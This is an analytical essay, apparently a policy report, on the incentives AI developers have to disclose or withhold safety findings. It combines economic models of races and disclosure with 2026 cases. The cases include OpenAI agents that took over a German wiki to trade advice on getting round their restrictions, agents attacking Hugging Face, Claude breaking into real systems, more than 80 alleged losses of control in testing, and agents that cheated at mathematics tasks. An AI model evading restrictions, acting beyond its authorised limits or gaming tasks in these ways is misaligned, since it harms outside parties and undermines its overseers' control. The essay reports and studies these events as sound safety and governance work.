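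It also matters who designs the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to choose simple pass/fail certificates, and that a regulator could improve the information available by raising the standard for a pass. A developer that chooses its own evaluation might well choose one whose result reveals little to anyone.

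Penalties for concealment can also backfire. In Dye's model, sellers must compensate buyers if an investigator later finds that they hid bad news, and heavier damages make sellers disclose less often under a wide range of conditions. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, so silence becomes more profitable. A fine paid to the state would not have this effect, because it would give buyers no reason to pay more.

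### The commercial reason to share

Developers may also have business reasons to share safety findings while guarding their other research. Customers can compare how well competing models do a task by trying them, but serious safety failures are so rare that a developer can't easily show its model is safer than a rival's. A customer who hears that one company's model has deceived a client may lose confidence in other companies' models too. In the condition qL > G + C from the previous section, a developer would then give up only a small lead G by sharing, and would suffer a large loss L from a rival's accident.

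In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that accidents at American chemical companies harmed other companies in the industry. This harm grew after a major crisis and shrank after the companies set up a body to regulate themselves. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will have the strongest commercial reason to help one another just after a disaster. A successful industry body might weaken that reason, because each company would have less to fear from its competitors' accidents.

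The argument is stronger for some findings than for others. A successful safety technique reflects well on its inventor, so reputation is no reason to withhold it. An accident or a failed precaution is embarrassing to admit, and the harm from disclosing it can outweigh the benefit even when secrecy gives no competitive advantage. Some safety findings do give a competitive advantage. Customers notice when a model refuses fewer harmless requests, so a developer has a reason to keep that kind of improvement from rivals. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that rivals could use some safety research to make their models more capable without using it for safety. A commenter on the post says companies would probably not want to publish work on scalable oversight by default. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check.

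Developers may do too little safety research even if they willingly share all of it. Suppose a tool for detecting escaped models would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million in expected losses. Together they would save $20 million, but none of them would spend $10 million to save itself $4 million. A developer that already had the tool might gladly give it away, because copies cost almost nothing and a rival's accident would hurt it too. But if each developer expects the others to share, each has a reason to wait for someone else to build the tool.

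*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that developers will take significantly less care than would be efficient, which it describes as a classic free-rider problem. It suggests that a well-designed insurance mandate could increase both developers' profits and public welfare by making all developers contribute to preventing a disaster. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a related problem between a developer and the companies that build products on its model. Competition generally makes those companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work to everyone else.

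*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that developers will invest too little in safety if customers cannot tell how safe a product is. This seems to apply to accidents in a developer's own test environment, which customers never see.

If underinvestment is the main problem, several developers may encounter the same hazard because none of them paid to look for it. More disclosure would do little to prevent that.

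### Informal channels

A finding that a developer doesn't publish may still reach its rivals, most obviously through staff who change employer. A researcher who moves to a competitor knows which methods failed at the old company, and may steer new colleagues away from them without revealing details. But the researcher knows only what the old company had found by the time they left. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder now at a rival, still had to ask publicly for details of the Hugging Face attack.

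Outside evaluators who work for several developers are well placed to notice when two of them make the same mistake, but whether they can warn anyone depends on their contracts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the published safety policies of 12 companies and found that none promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Evaluators can also miss problems, as Anthropic's evaluation partner did when Claude broke into real systems.

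*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews by outsiders working inside a developer, describes arrangements ranging from complete confidentiality to continuing public reports. Under one of them, the developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. The paper notes that this disclosure gives outsiders no information about what the evaluators found. But if no findings are published, outsiders may be able to infer a good deal. In the example above, a rival that knows a developer has tested for a hazard, and sees no result, should raise its estimate from 0.33 to 1, assuming the review was certain to detect the hazard and the developer would have published good news.

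Rumours can have a similar effect. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who may find out whether a firm has received information without learning what it is. The more likely they are to find out, the less the firm withholds. An employee who lets slip that a company has finished an evaluation may therefore put pressure on it to publish, even without revealing the result.

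Independent researchers and competitors can test models that are already on the market. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, show that firms have a reason to test competitors' products for violations of safety rules, because a regulator may block the sale of a product found to violate them. They find that relying on competitors' tests works well in industries with a moderate number of competitors, each with a strong brand and high quality, which roughly describes frontier AI. When the regulator does its own testing, competitors test less, and firms may put less effort into complying. But outsiders can test only released models, so they would not see an escape from an internal test environment or an error in training.

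Journalists and leaks can expose such internal events, but often late. Reuters revealed the takeover of the German wiki only in September 2026, months after it happened. A rival that learned of it from the news would have had no warning before any trial it ran over the summer.

Several unreliable channels can together give a rival a good chance of learning about a withheld finding. If staff moves, shared evaluators, independent researchers and leaks each had an independent 20% chance of bringing a given finding to a rival in time, the rival would hear of it 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The true figure is probably lower for the findings that matter most. All four channels are more likely to carry dramatic or long-standing problems, so they tend to carry the same news, and a minor near miss from last month may not reach a rival through any of them. Rivals are also more likely to learn a general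 lesson, such as that test environments leak, than the technical details they would need to fix their own.

### Overlooked accidents and unheeded warnings

Developers can repeat each other's accidents even when nobody conceals them. They can't share a finding they haven't made, even informally, and they run far more tests than people can read through, so an accident may sit unnoticed in the logs for months, as Anthropic's break-ins did. A developer may also learn of a rival's accident and do nothing because it is under pressure to ship its next model.

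The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term.

Haste can make a warning useless. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $50 million, and the developer estimates a 5% chance of one in its next test. A check that would reliably prevent the accident is then worth up to $2.5 million. If a rival's warning raises that estimate to 20%, the check is worth up to $10 million. The developer should run a check that takes two engineers a day even without a warning. If the check would delay a release and cost $15 million in lost sales, the warned developer will still skip it. The warning changes the decision only if the check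 costs between $2.5 million and $10 million.

This calculation assumes the developer counts only its own losses. If an accident would also do $200 million of harm to other people, the check would be worth up to $12.5 million to society before any warning and up to $50 million after one. A developer that ignores the harm to others will run many trials it ought to stop, even if it is well informed. Liability or regulation would address that problem more directly than disclosure would.

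One developer's secrecy can contribute to another's inattention, though, because developers learn what to search for from the accidents that others publish. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI had described a similar one. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on overlooking them.

A company may also prefer not to know about safety problems. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms test less when they would have to publish the results, and a developer might keep poor logs or postpone a search of its records for the same reason. To outsiders, this looks like an honest lapse, but it needs a different remedy. Help with monitoring suits a company that missed a problem by mistake, whereas deliberate ignorance calls for a legal duty to monitor.

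### Telling inattention from concealment

The best evidence would be dated internal records showing when each incident occurred, when someone able to act on it understood it, and when the company first told anyone outside. A long delay before that person understood the incident suggests inattention, and a long delay afterwards suggests concealment, unless the company was repairing a flaw that others could have exploited. Comparing how long a developer takes to publish good and bad results would also help. A developer that is merely slow to write things up should take about as long with either kind, whereas one that is hiding problems should publish its good results sooner.

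An outside auditor could also run the same detector over every developer's past test logs and compare the results with each company's internal list of incidents. Accidents missing from the list were overlooked or never recorded, while those the company listed but never disclosed are withheld findings. The ratio between the two would give the first real estimate of how often companies fail to disclose accidents because they don't know about them.

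To find out whether warnings prevent repeat accidents, researchers could compare other developers' accident rates before and after one developer publishes the details of a hazard. If secrecy has been causing the repeats, accidents involving that hazard should fall relative to accidents involving unpublished hazards. If haste is the cause, the rate should hardly change. Researchers would have to count accidents by the date they happened, not the date someone discovered them, because publication prompts companies to search their records, and the old accidents they find could look like a rise in new ones.

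Rivals' own records would help explain the result. If an engineer read the warning and proposed a check, but a manager turned it down to meet a launch date, the company had the warning and was in too much of a hurry to act on it. If a competitor had understood the hazard months earlier, but nobody at the company knew of it until its own accident, secrecy is the more likely cause. Even then, there would need to be evidence that the company acted on comparable warnings when it did receive them.

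## The case that more disclosure can add risk

Disclosing a safety finding can help prevent one accident but contribute to another. A company that reads a rival's incident report may learn how far along the rival is and hurry to overtake it, or it may put off its own tests and wait for the next report. Attackers can also use what the report reveals. A company that expects to be punished for the problems it finds may stop looking for them.

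### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

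A team receives 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival wins with a safe AI, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 don't know anyone's capability, even their own, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but raises its chance of causing a disaster by the same amount. An extra win is worth less than 1 unless the AI is completely safe, so the gain doesn't make up for the added risk. Both teams therefore take every precaution, and there is no risk of disaster.

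If each team knows only its own capability, c, it sets its safety level, s, at c/2. Weak teams take fewer precautions because they would otherwise have little chance of winning. The danger comes from races in which both teams are weak, since one of them has to win.

If both teams' capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between them. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 if it wants to stay ahead. If it chose 0.5, its rival could overtake it with any safety level below 0.3, and the rival would prefer a nearly 30% chance of success to certain defeat. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

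The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in both columns when the teams know nothing. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, publishing everyone's capability raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second, where the teams are less hostile and skill counts for less. Two races show why publication can raise or lower risk. Suppose again that e = 1 and µ = 2, and that the stronger team has a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, it runs a 25% risk whoever its rival is. Once capabilities are public, it runs an 80% risk against a rival at 1.3 and no risk against a rival at 0.3.

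Armstrong and colleagues call their result an information hazard, meaning true information that people would be better off without. They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability and enmity are low, and to keep it private when either is higher. But they note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need, and they list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. In their model, if openness halved enmity in the first column, the risk with public capabilities would be 23%, compared with 33% under secrecy.

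### Races with luck, and races with a response

In this model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If one of two competing states has a lead of k after paying for its precautions, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time when m is 2, and 77% of the time when m is 6. In their main numerical example, in which µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. When luck matters more, a state with a close rival gains little by cutting corners, so both soon become careful. A state that doesn't know how strong its rival is adjusts more slowly.

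The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give also suggest that accurate information can either prevent a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, however, revealed that the two countries were close in space technology and led the United States to speed up a delayed satellite project. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases hardly test it.

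It is unclear how decisive a lead in AI is. The leading developers have often overtaken one another, which suggests that a small lead does little to decide the outcome. But a company may cut more corners if it believes the next advance will give it a permanent lead.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can keep responding to each other, which reverses the conclusion about capability. Each can limit development to the pace of safety research because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. This threat is a weaker deterrent if new capabilities stay hidden for a while. For example, if safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development and a rival sees new capabilities only after six months, a company that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of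 full-speed work before the rival can react.

Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, the companies can sustain restraint only if this delay is short enough. If the risk is very low, they cannot sustain it, and if it is very high, they can however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Capability information is therefore most dangerous when companies can use it only to race harder, and less dangerous when they can also use it to check that others are keeping to an agreement.

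### What a safety finding reveals

All these models concern what competitors know about each other's capability. A safety finding describes a hazard, and it may reveal a lot about capability or almost nothing. Rivals who read about the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's models exploited in July 2026 also learned something about how well those models could hack. They could learn little about Claude's skill from an account of the open connection it used.

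Evaluation results are hard to separate from information about capability because many evaluations measure capability directly. Evaluators also use special prompts and tools to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use the same methods to improve its product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to think step by step, which evaluators found valuable and developers have since built into some of their products. The paper treats these methods as sensitive, and standards for reporting incidents as much less so. It is about rival countries, but the distinction also applies to companies.

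Helping a weaker competitor can itself be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models rival states, finds that when the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A disclosure that helped it catch up could therefore lead it to run risky trials sooner.

But a safety finding can also reduce how much precautions slow a team down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Suppose a shared technique halves that slowdown for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and each team still knows only its own capability. The risk then falls from 33% to 8%. If sharing the technique also reveals both teams' capabilities, the risk falls only to 23%. In that case, sharing raises the risk overall only if the technique reduces the slowdown by less than about 24%.

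News of a hazard that nobody can fix has no such effect. If the hazard lowers every team's chance of success in the same proportion, winning and letting a rival win both become less valuable, and each team chooses the same level of safety as before. A real company could respond to such news by stopping, which the teams in the model can't do. But a company determined to continue will benefit much more from a warning that includes a fix.

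Rivals can often share a repair without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. An AI developer could likewise describe a faulty test server and how to fix it without disclosing how its model found the fault.

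A leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the weaker competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of risky technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping to it.

### Waiting for others to test

Disclosure could also leave companies with too little reason to run their own tests. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) study players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one of unknown value, and who can all see the results. A player who tries the risky option bears any loss alone, while everyone learns from the trial. Each player therefore has a reason to free-ride by waiting for others to experiment. Players also have a weaker incentive to experiment now, because their results may lead others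 to run trials they can learn from later.

In the simpler version by Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, the risky option is either good or worthless, and the first success proves that it is good. One example is a group of health authorities testing a new drug. As failures accumulate, they become more pessimistic and eventually give up. If N players worked together, they would stop once the probability that the option is good fell below

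ρs / ((ρ + N)(g − s) + ρs)

Here s is the payoff from the safe option, g is the average payoff from the risky one if it is good, and ρ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. If g is twice s and ρ is 1, a single player stops trying the risky option when the probability that it is good falls to 33%, while five players working together stop at 14%. Keller and colleagues find that when the five act separately and all follow the same strategy, they stop at 33%, as a single player would, which is much too early for their common good.

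*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner and colleagues, 2019) shows that players in many models of this kind can avoid this outcome and experiment the efficient amount if their strategies are less restricted than economists usually assume.

Giving up early may be an advantage when trials are dangerous. In these models, a bad option yields nothing but does no other harm, so skipping a trial only loses information. When each trial can injure outsiders, companies that consider only their own losses will run too many, and free-riding partly corrects this. Secrecy can lead to even more trials, as in Renault and colleagues' model of hidden results.

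The trials companies avoid may be the ones that would have revealed a hazard before deployment. Suppose five developers are about to deploy similar models. There is a 20% chance that the models share a hazard that would cause an accident at each company, costing each one $20 million. A test costs $1 million and reveals the hazard in time to fix it, but it has a 2% chance of causing an accident that harms only outsiders.

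If results stay secret, every developer tests, because spending $1 million avoids an expected loss of $4 million. If results are public, each developer would rather someone else paid for the test. When all five developers reason the same way and cannot coordinate, each has about a 29% chance of testing.

| | Average number of tests | Chance that nobody tests | Average number of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
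| Results secret | 5 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Results public, each developer decides alone | 1.5 | 18% | 0.21 |
| Results public, one developer has to test | 1 | 0% | 0.02 |

In this example, disclosure alone doubles the number of accidents, because the developers sometimes all deploy without a test. Disclosure does better than secrecy if tests are more dangerous. If each test has a 10% chance of causing harm, secrecy leads to 0.5 accidents on average and disclosure to about 0.32. In both cases, the best arrangement is to publish the results and make somebody responsible for the test. The other developers could share the cost.

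The example probably exaggerates how much real developers would free-ride. It assumes that one test answers the question for every developer, but each company trains its own model and can't be sure that a rival's result applies to its own. A developer in a hurry to release also can't wait for a competitor to test first. But the differences between models also make a rival's warning less useful, so where free-riding is a small problem, the benefit of disclosure may be small too.

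### Helping attackers

A detailed account of how a model broke out of a test environment could help someone break into a similar one. Computer security researchers have long dealt with this problem by delaying publication. They tell the software's maker about a flaw privately and publish later, usually after 90 days, with a possible extension of 30 days.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which keeping a flaw secret until it is patched works. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must be able to patch it before they find it, and users must be able to install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet. Different people's AI agents can find the same flaw independently and cheaply, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks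 to hours.

Landolt and colleagues study how a company should release a model that is good at hacking. An attacker needs only a working attack, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the model at the same time therefore leaves the attacker's advantage in place. In their simulations, defenders do better if they get the model first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release.

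The same order would suit safety findings. Companies that run the same kind of server need the technical details immediately, and the public can have them once those companies have made repairs. Delaying disclosure to rivals as well would defeat the purpose, because a developer may run the dangerous trial during a 90-day wait.

How long the public should wait depends on the finding. Anthropic and OpenAI both mistakenly exposed a model's chain of thought to the system that assigns rewards. Knowing about this mistake is of little use to an attacker, so there was no security reason to delay publishing it. The decision is much harder for a method that removes the safeguards from a model anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies and a delay would only postpone the harm unless someone found a defence in the meantime.

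Some developers already allow for such differences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Microsoft's commitment to publish evaluations and risk classifications "with care taken to minimize information hazards". The qualification is reasonable, but a company could also use it to justify leaving out embarrassing information. An outside body that sees the full finding could check that the company has withheld only what is dangerous.

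Sharing findings with a small group has risks too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about government AI safety institutes, warns that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. It adds that companies may stop volunteering information if an institute passes on too much of what they consider proprietary. A small group also excludes independent researchers and smaller developers, who may be running the same kind of trial.

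*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that technology companies made similar arguments about computer security, claiming that transparency would expose their intellectual property and discourage innovation. Transparency grew despite those objections and does not appear to have crippled the industry, which offers some reassurance about the commercial effects of openness. It doesn't settle how to handle disclosure of a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

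### Penalties for what a company finds

Disclosure rules can also discourage a company from looking for problems, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Fines and lawsuits add to this effect if companies face them for problems they knew about but not for problems they never looked for.

Suppose a company can search its old test logs at a cost c. With probability p it finds a hazard, and by fixing it avoids a loss of v. But once it has the finding, it also faces a penalty F, which includes fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. It will search only if

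p(v − F) > c

If p is 0.2, v is $20 million and c is $1 million, the company searches as long as the penalty is below $15 million. Above that, it does better not to search. This assumes that the company can't hide a hazard it finds. If it can, a heavy penalty may lead it to hide the hazard instead.

One remedy is to punish companies for failing to look. If a regulator would discover the neglected hazard with probability a and impose a fine D, the condition becomes

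p(v + aD − F) > c

With F at $18 million, the company in the example would not search. A 50% chance of a $10 million fine for neglect would lead it to search. The fine works only if the regulator can tell what a reasonable search would have found, which is difficult when the hazard is new.

The other remedy is to reduce F for companies that report promptly, as aviation regulators do for some kinds of safety report. A law could prevent anyone from using the report as evidence in a lawsuit, while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence. The company would then have less reason to avoid looking for problems, but it would still have to pay for harm it caused. If the law also excused the accident, companies would have less reason to prevent accidents.

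Legal protection can't stop customers from leaving, so a company that fears bad publicity more than fines may search its logs only if the regulator agrees to warn rivals without naming the company.

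## What developers have kept back, and their reasons

A company that expects its findings to harm it has a reason to hide them, but that doesn't prove any company has. The best-documented case of withholding is OpenAI's silence about the German wiki its agents took over.

### The wiki incident

DSEwiki, a site for German software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. Then AI agents added roughly 17,000 posts in about four weeks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), four researchers led by the safety group Nightingale rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to share answers and trade advice on getting round their restrictions.

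The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, many of which mentioned OpenAI, and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service. This evidence suggested that OpenAI was involved but did not prove it, since anyone can invent a user name. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September.

*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the main dates, as does Willison, a programmer who turned the researchers' data into a searchable database.

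| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first post on DSEwiki |
| June | A moderator starts deleting the posts, and agents create backup pages |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network browse the wiki |
| 22 June | The posting stops |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 10 August | Members of Congress ask OpenAI about other incidents |
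| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the attack that leaves out the wiki |
| 31 August | OpenAI answers Congress without disclosing the wiki |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters reveal the episode |

The visits on 21 June suggest that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki by then and shut the agents down the next day. This inference is compatible with Reuters' report that the company's leaders had known for weeks, if staff dealt with the problem in June and leaders learned of it later. In that case, poor internal communication may explain the first part of the silence, but not the last few weeks of it.

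Some of Reuters' reporting relies on unnamed employees who, as Nolan recounts, said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. A related allegation was that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* quotes the company calling that claim false. The denial does not address what executives may have said.

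Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found several other websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept searching for more. OpenAI said it was still notifying parties affected by its models in less significant ways.

### OpenAI's reason for not disclosing it

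OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, "largely as a research question". It described such behaviour in research publications and in the safety documents it issues with new models. The Hugging Face attack had breached the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it as a security incident and announced it. OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already documented. It also told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report about it.

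This explanation has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed a European code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category. A company that sorts events into security incidents and research results could easily treat this one as a research result and leave it for a later paper.

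That is harder to believe about August. In a letter of 10 August, Casar (2026) and 28 other members of Congress asked how often in the past year an OpenAI agent had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. OpenAI didn't need a reporting standard to answer. Its reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but didn't describe or count them, as Casar (2026) complained on 2 September. Mowshowitz calls this a cover-up. Nobody has proved that OpenAI intended to hide the events, but by then it had at least passed up a direct invitation to disclose them.

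Other developers could also have used the finding to decide which of their trials to watch. The Hugging Face attack began in a hacking test, so a rival that knew only about that attack might have tightened its hacking tests and nothing else. But the agents on the wiki had an ordinary search task, and as Mowshowitz notes, the episode showed that agents could organise themselves to cheat even when the task was harmless.

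Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, went further and doubted that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. Disclosure would have taught OpenAI little about its own agents, so she could be right only if outside pressure had made the company stop its tests or monitor them better. OpenAI could also have taken either step without disclosing anything.

### More than 80 losses of control

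On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar events. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

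The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but has yet to prove. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. It also promised to keep sharing information with the attorney general, but did not dispute the figure of 80 or address the state's claims about the subpoenas.

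California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents", but the incidents may not all be comparable. An agent that reached a forbidden website for a few seconds could also count as a loss of control. Without descriptions of the incidents, outsiders can't tell how many of them a rival could have learned from.

Even so, most of the 80 incidents have probably not been made public. OpenAI published accounts of six in September, in addition to the Hugging Face attack and the wiki. If it had described another dozen by November, and all 20 were among the 80, about 60 would still have no public account. An unnamed OpenAI employee had earlier said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", which is consistent with a total of this size. The quotation is second-hand, from a letter to OpenAI in which Blumenthal (2026), a US senator,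 cites *Time* magazine.

If California is right about the subpoenas, even a regulator with legal powers could not get the details, so it had little to pass on to other developers, regardless of what the law allowed it to share.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has not disclosed its totals. Casar (2026) asked the company how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, and says its reply did not address the question. Anthropic also said it had run follow-up experiments on break-ins by its own models, but told Casar very little about the results. The experiments tested what the model had believed about its situation, so the results could help a rival design a safer test. Anthropic has promised further investigation and an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so the findings may only be delayed.

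### The missing risk assessments

In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by leaving out risk assessments it had promised. The law requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. OpenAI had issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, with risk tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

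Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety documents for the three major releases that followed. These were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The tiers' absence is a matter of public record. The Midas Project alleges that it breaks the law, while OpenAI says it is confident that it complies.

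OpenAI did assess the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks. Under that policy it gave Astra its highest rating for hacking risk. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the kind of danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

OpenAI may have assessed the risk and withheld the result, or it may have made no assessment under the new policy and so had no finding to withhold. A rival could read the silence as bad news only if it trusted OpenAI to keep its promise to assess every model.

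An earlier dispute shows that a company can lack a result its own safety case depends on. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a similar charge from the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that its policy was ambiguously worded, but said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combine high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed this model lacked the second ability. That same month, according to Casar's August letter, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability. OpenAI had disclosed this weakness, but a rival could not have learned from its tests whether such a model was safe.

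### Protecting a lead

The best evidence that developers keep back research for competitive reasons concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its vetting of research papers and begun to delay strategically important ones on generative AI by six months. Some of the researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad.

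A six-month delay could matter a great deal for safety, since a rival may train and release a new model in that time. But the report was mainly about research papers, and rules that delay papers on new training methods need not delay accounts of accidents. DeepMind has also kept publishing unflattering results. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes DeepMind's work on a group of agents that were supposed to solve mathematics problems and started to cheat.

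An incident report can reveal commercially useful details, such as how a company sets tasks for its agents, how it rewards them and how many it runs at once. Casar wanted OpenAI to release the exact instructions and scoring rules from the Hugging Face test, which published reports described but did not reproduce. A competitor might learn something from the originals about how OpenAI trains its agents to persist with difficult problems.

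Bad evaluation results can give away a model's design. One concern about OpenAI's Astra is that its chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour. Blumenthal linked this to "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", technical changes that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A rival that reads the result can therefore guess at how OpenAI built the model. OpenAI published the result anyway, so its wish to protect the design was not decisive.

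Companies can usually remove the sensitive parts of a finding before publishing it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack, notes that OpenAI redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. If a few redactions were enough for such a large incident, they would have been enough for the wiki.

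A warning about the wiki would also have given away little of OpenAI's lead. OpenAI could have told rivals that agents with ordinary search tasks were posting on public websites, and advised them to check their logs. Rivals would have saved some investigation but learned almost nothing about how to build a better model. The lost lead, G, was therefore small in the earlier condition for disclosure, qL > G + C. If OpenAI chose to keep quiet, the reason was more likely C, the harm it expected from admitting the incident.

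### Protecting a reputation

By the time OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki incident, the company was answering questions from journalists and Congress about the Hugging Face attack. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report, says that OpenAI kept the incident secret amid the fallout from that attack. The timing is consistent with OpenAI wanting to avoid a second embarrassing story that summer, but an overworked team might also have put the wiki aside.

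OpenAI also had investors to consider. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, the company was preparing a large stock market listing in August. A company about to sell shares has an interest in avoiding reports that it can't control its products. It also has a reason to be frank, because investors who buy without knowing of a serious problem may later sue. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI mentioned the listing when deciding what to say about the wiki.

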